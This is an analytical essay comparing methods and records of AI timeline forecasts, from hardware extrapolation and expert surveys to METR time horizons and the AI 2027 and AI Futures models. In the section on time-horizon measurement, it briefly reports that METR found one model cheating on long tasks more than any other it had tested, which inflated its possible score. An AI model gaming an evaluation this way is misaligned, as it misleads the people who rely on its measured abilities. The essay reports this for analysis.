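Economists could test their models against decades of quarterly figures, but the first people to put a date on human-level AI had almost no record of AI progress to extend. They used a sparse mechanistic model instead, extending the record of computer hardware and assuming that intelligence would follow. The main alternative has been to ask experts, in surveys or forecasting tournaments. Institutions use expert panels, much as they use detailed models, to draw on a wide range of specialist knowledge, though a panel is not strictly a detailed model. There are now enough AI test scores for a third method, which is to extend the line on a graph of past scores. This is a naive baseline because it does not explain why scores rise.

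### Dating human-level AI from computing power

The hardware calculation needs three numbers: the computing power of a human brain, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys now, and the time that power takes to double. The result is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(brain's power ÷ computer's power)

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and he thought robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019 and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded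 the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, though the average of his probability distribution was 2028.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's, but that gap is only 11 doublings. It moves the forecast date by 11 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, or by 22 years if it doubles every two years. People who disagreed this much about the brain could therefore still name similar decades.

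Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10 trillion calculations per second in the early 2000s, and a $699 graphics card passed it in 2017, well ahead of his schedule. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. A $1,499 graphics card from 2020 performed about 36 trillion standard calculations per second, less than one five-hundredth of his target, although the gap is smaller with less precise arithmetic.

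Most of the forecasts of intelligence are not due yet. Legg's most likely year passed without a system that could match people at everything, but 2028 is still ahead, as are Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's 2038. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure in the early 2000s but fell far short of human ability, so hardware alone was not enough.

The mechanism has also changed since Moravec and Kurzweil, who relied on computing getting cheaper. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, so a dollar bought twice as much roughly every two years. But the price of renting an older AI chip, the Nvidia H100, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand was growing faster than supply. The total supply of computing power for AI kept growing, and the amount added each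 quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Companies have been spending far more, which a forecast based on the price of a personal computer leaves out.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers mostly gave later dates. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2040 that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about a harder goal, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. A repeat of the survey in 2022 moved that date one year earlier, to 2060, and another in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, moved it 13 years earlier, to 2047.

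The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answer should be nearly the same as for every task, but in 2023 the combined forecast for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the one for tasks. No single account of how AI develops could produce both dates, so the respondents were probably not working from one.

None of these long-range forecasts can be scored by December 2026, but some shorter-range ones from 2016 can. Researchers expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026. AI did both, and it wrote the essays about three years earlier than expected.

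### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forecasting tournament whose questions have deadlines gives a better test. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. On four questions about AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

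| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold level in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four at once are stronger evidence, but all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

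The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. Raising every forecast of technical progress to correct for pessimism about AI would have made these forecasts worse.

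Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median was more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

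The two rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The overall result therefore does not show that a line on a graph would have predicted the Olympiad medal. A forecaster has no line to extend for a yes-or-no milestone with no earlier scores.

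Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with forecasters' views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which limits how much weight a good short-run record can give to a long-run estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a more recent panel of experts, who gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Nobody can check those figures against the benchmark scores that experts got wrong.

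### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A different group of forecasters predicted benchmark results much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published the results.

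| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

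The median forecasts were close on most of the five and beat a forecast of no change on all of them. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 71.7% while the survey was open. A forecast of 71.7% would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median.

The biggest miss was on Cybench, partly because some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the benchmark's trend. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because regulators and the public might react badly. That was sensible reasoning about how institutions behave, but it also made the forecast worse.

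As in the tournament, views about the long run did not predict accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

Forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same multiple of the corrected figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a single year, when many respondents had extrapolated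 from two- or threefold growth.

Both trend extrapolation and judgment failed here. The respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so its trend line soon runs out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time. Its staff pay skilled programmers to attempt a set of software tasks, record how long each takes, and then give the same tasks to an AI model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

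chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, and is a quarter of h if k is 1. Both horizons measure how long a task takes a person, not the model, which usually finishes several times faster.

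Wiblin reports that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. Yearly growth therefore rose from 3.3-fold to eightfold.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that she based her forecast on the trend and still underestimated progress. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March she guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

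In November, METR released measurements from a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A five-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 40 hours after a year. The recent trend was therefore about right, the long-run trend was too slow, and Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours looks too high so far. METR has added longer tasks since January, so the comparison is only rough.

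Expert forecasts fell further behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel, conducted from April 20 to May 11. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Both forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months, the pace of two years earlier. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

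The median expert also did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete by September 2027 even at the old pace. The experts must have either expected progress to slow down or not done this calculation.

The panel gave still later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates could still be right even though the panel's benchmark forecasts were too slow, because progress on software tasks may not carry over to every other job.

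### What the time horizon measures

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding every success, but real work is messier. Wiblin adds that METR's human testers are new to each task, and that someone who already knew the software might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

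Equal steps on the time-horizon graph are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Keeping the same doubling time beyond 30 minutes required more improvement than is apparent from the graph.

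Individual readings are also very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a result of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The two results differ by 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress.

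The slope is much better established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The slope, which drives the forecast, is therefore what METR measures best, unless the testers on the harder tasks were also more skilled. The analyst could not check this, and it could change the slope.

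### The trend line against the mechanism

The benchmark trend and the growth of computing power are easy to confuse because both are exponential curves. A forecaster can extend METR's line without any view about computing power. The mechanistic claim, that more computing power produces more ability, is stronger. It implies that progress should speed up when developers sharply increase the computing they use.

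In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly compelling arguments in early 2025 for very fast progress. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and starting much larger training runs, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon's doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135, so progress was faster than before but much closer to the trend than to the jump those arguments suggested.

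Trend lines have had other successes. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

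But a trend line can break without warning. One team measured how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has also risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even this newer trend.

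For forecasts up to about a year ahead, the naive baseline has the best record, provided it uses recent data. It beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament and was more accurate than the expert panel in 2026. But the forecaster has to judge how much recent data to use, and the four-month doubling time looks like the obvious choice partly because we now know it predicted well.

Forecasts based on computing power have had less success. They could not predict the pace of progress within a given year, and the main ones are still unresolved. But they offered dates when there was no benchmark trend to extend. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg put human-level AI in the 2020s or 2030s, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 put it around 2061. Researchers have since moved toward the earlier dates. This is mild evidence for the computing-based forecasts, since expert opinion can change without the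 technology arriving.

AI itself may cause the next break in the trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators attributed most of the continuing speedup to AI doing AI research, but the published report omits their evidence. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and extrapolating a fixed slope will underestimate progress even when the data is recent. Estimating the size of that error in advance requires a model of the feedback, and several groups have built one.

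## AI timeline models with 33, 8 and 3 parameters

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020), the best-known forecast of human-level AI from the early 2020s, improved on Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware calculations by estimating how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, not just to run one. It left out AI's own contribution to AI research. Later forecasters still emphasized computing power but included that contribution, first in very detailed models and then in simpler ones.

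### Biological Anchors

Cotra started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. She then estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the number of operations developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use them. As in the hardware forecasts, the date follows from the size of the gap between GPT-3 and the required level and how fast that gap closes.

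Nobody knew how many operations would be enough, so Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called anchors. One was the total computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Critics found this anchor absurd. The choice of anchor changes the forecast date less than it seems, because if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, needing ten times as many operations adds only 1.8 years.

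The growth rate matters much more. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared the rates assumed by Cotra and a later modeler, Tom Davidson, with data that Epoch AI collected afterward.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

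Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing fairly accurately. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth of effective compute.

Alexander estimates that human-level AI is about twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. Closing that gap takes 22 years at the assumed growth rate and 12 at the actual one, so the error in growth alone adds about a decade to the forecast. Cotra's full model gave a median in the early 2050s, partly because it allowed growth to slow. Davidson's version, which added AI's help with AI research, gave 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, it gives 2030.

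Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Over the next seven years, the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody had yet built. Alexander suggests the error arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy problem with little left to improve, while the most advanced systems had much more room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

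### One wrong number or a wrong method

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one estimate ruined the result. He has some stake in this conclusion, since he helped write a later forecast that also relies on the growth of effective compute. The blogger nostalgebraist had made a related criticism years earlier, arguing that a seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about the price of computing and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

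Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and expected researchers to find new techniques that would make the calculation irrelevant. He therefore thought human-level AI would arrive well before 2050. Alexander replies that no such techniques have appeared. Other critics say they have, because since 2024 developers have made large gains by letting models reason at length before answering, which Cotra's calculation did not cover. They also object to averaging the anchors, which cannot help if none of them has any connection to the true answer.

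The evidence supports Alexander on growth rates but does little to test the anchors. His corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but human-level AI has not arrived, so the date remains unconfirmed. If the estimate of the number of operations needed is wrong by a factor of 100,000, the date moves by another five years, even at the actual growth rate.

Cotra's range was also too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out a flaw in her method in 2022, which was that she had used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

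### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The simpler of the two models behind the scenario extended METR's time horizon, using the version for 80% success. It started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

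4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Eli Lifland and a colleague disagreed about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague chose six weeks. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching six weeks takes about 10 doublings and reaching ten years takes about 16. The choice of threshold mattered less than the shape of the curve. On this curve, the thresholds are 29 and 37 months away, so the 80-fold disagreement changes the date by only eight months. With a constant doubling time, it would change the date by more than two years.

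A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized that shape. The formula never gives more than 45 months, however large n is, so even an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach any horizon within that time. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months, but both matched the past about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

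The physicist also ran the model backward and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%. Reading the code showed that the simulation for the second, more complicated model never used the curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skill. The forecasters entered their own dates instead.

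The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty and corrected the code. One fix moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. That fix, corrections from another critic and a few of the forecasters' own together moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build one with a finite amount of computing, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. They also said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to a nanosecond should lengthen the first doubling time to match. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they do not show that each doubling should take 10% less time or that the effect should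 begin at 15 minutes.

METR's measurements for the rest of 2025 were close to the forecast. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. But a fast exponential curve and a gently accelerating one look much the same over nine months, so this match does not settle the dispute.

### The model with 33 parameters

The team published a replacement in December 2025, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it can replace all of a company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. The third covers progress from there to superintelligence.

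This model makes time horizons depend on effective compute instead of calendar time. If the first doubling requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude, the next requires dτ, the one after that d²τ, and so on. If d is 1, growth is exponential and 20 doublings require 20τ. With the modelers' central estimate of 0.92, they require only about 10τ. AI then speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model also includes limits on computing power and human labor, the need for computers to run experiments, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

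These additions made the forecast much later. With Lifland's central settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two years of the difference came from a smaller speedup from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research, and a programming error in it had exaggerated the early speedup. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, limits on experiments added another, and new parameter values accounted for the rest. The modelers say their own changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence about AI did.

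The date still depended heavily on d. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029, but replacing his accelerating curve with an exponential one moved it to 2034. Combining the exponential curve with the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Changing the shape of this one curve therefore moved the date about as much as the whole revision of the model did.

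### The model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, spent about 15 hours reducing the model to eight parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he objected that d alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considered time horizons too poorly defined to settle its value and removed them. His model has two equations:

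dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human research labor, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half, human labor goes twice as far. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute to progress, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute.

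Kwa chose cautious assumptions, namely that the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, and that a shortage of human labor on the remaining tasks always holds back progress. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. He found that v and β affect the date most and that the other parameters have modest effects.

A rough calculation shows why v matters so much. Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the low end of that range and about 240 million at the high end. At his starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the transition takes 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. Using the middle of his ranges for v and for the starting level of automation, the same arithmetic gives 99% automation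 in late 2031. This is close to the full simulation because the feedback and the later slowdown in computing power, which the arithmetic omits, nearly cancel out.

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is true of the dates, but it does not show that either model is accurate. He wanted to test his model on earlier data but could not, because AI contributed too little to AI research before 2025.

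### The model with three parameters

Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if enough data existed. By August 2026 he had some. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed a model with one equation:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

The model uses uplift minus one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and leads to May 2028.

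| Estimates | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The forecast depends little on the uplift needed, which is an advantage over time horizons, but heavily on the present uplift, which is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR believed its method underestimated the effect. Programmers are poor judges of their own speed, as an earlier METR experiment showed when AI tools slowed experienced programmers down but they thought the tools had sped them up.

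The doubling time also comes mostly from such surveys. Anthropic's figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The modelers lengthened this to 3.5 months because the survey followed an unusually capable new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling time is unaffected if employees exaggerate the gain from AI by the same proportion in every survey, but if they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, the true growth is slower than the surveys suggest.

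### What the extra parameters add

The three models do not all predict the same event, and only one follows AI past the automation of research.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Coding-uplift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 | 3 |
| Event predicted | Automated Coder | 99% of AI research automated | Automated Coder |
| Date when published | 2029 (Kokotajlo), late 2030 (Lifland) | 2032 | May 2028 |
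| AI speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Progress after full automation | Yes | No | No |

The extra detail changed Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder very little. In August, the large model gave him a date of about December 2027, five months earlier than the simple formula did. By then, the large model had three ways of estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and they led to similar dates.

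The forecasts depended more on the settings than on the choice of model. After adjusting the model's output by judgment, Kokotajlo put the median date for AI automating coding at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. A reader therefore learns more about the date by comparing these three people's assumptions than by studying most of the equations.

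The larger model is more useful for forecasting what happens after the Automated Coder. The coding-uplift formula stops at that point, so it cannot be used to estimate whether superintelligence would follow in months or decades. In August, Lifland and colleagues added a delay for retraining, because a better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a new AI system with it. This change made very fast transitions less likely in the model. It also let them estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power, which is not possible with a trend in survey answers.

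### Grading *AI 2027*

These milestones are still in the future, so the best available check is on the scenario's shorter-range predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also published this grading.

The best coding system scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to AI research was smaller than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had come to believe that they had overestimated it at the start.

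Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 65% depends on how they combined the results. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep that topic from dominating. This was sensible, though they were grading their own work and could choose among several averages.

The estimated pace rose during 2026. A July note by Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier over the same period. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a shift from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the median then moved to November 2027.

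A pace of 65% or 75% is still fast compared with most forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated it, and that those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which gave the feedback models their first serious test. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this part of the *AI 2027*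 scenario five months ahead of schedule.

Less than three months earlier, their detailed model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The 2025 revision had delayed the forecast mainly by lowering its estimate of the early speedup from AI, which now appeared too low. The revision corrected real mistakes, so the old model may have been closer partly by luck.

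Kwa's smaller model would have done no better. It gives a speedup in software research of about 1.2 by November 2026 when each parameter is set to the middle of its range, and reaches 1.7 only when nearly all of them are set to their most aggressive values. Kwa removed most of the larger model's assumptions but kept the one that computing power limits what extra labor can achieve. This test doesn't apply to the three-parameter formula, which makes no prediction about overall progress.

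How badly the model failed depends on METR's estimate. At the bottom of its range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2, close to what Kwa's equations give. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but could not reach strong conclusions about the cause.

They then tried several simple methods of predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how many research tasks AI performs gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. To use the large model, they kept only the simulations that matched a speedup of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. But such a speedup was very unlikely under the model, so this date comes from a small group of extreme simulations. When they also required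 a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date became later.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation, in which superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

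Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes years to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

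The blogger nostalgebraist, who criticized Biological Anchors, disputes the cause of the acceleration in a November entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. If so, its progress should continue at the new, faster rate, whereas the feedback models imply that it will keep speeding up.

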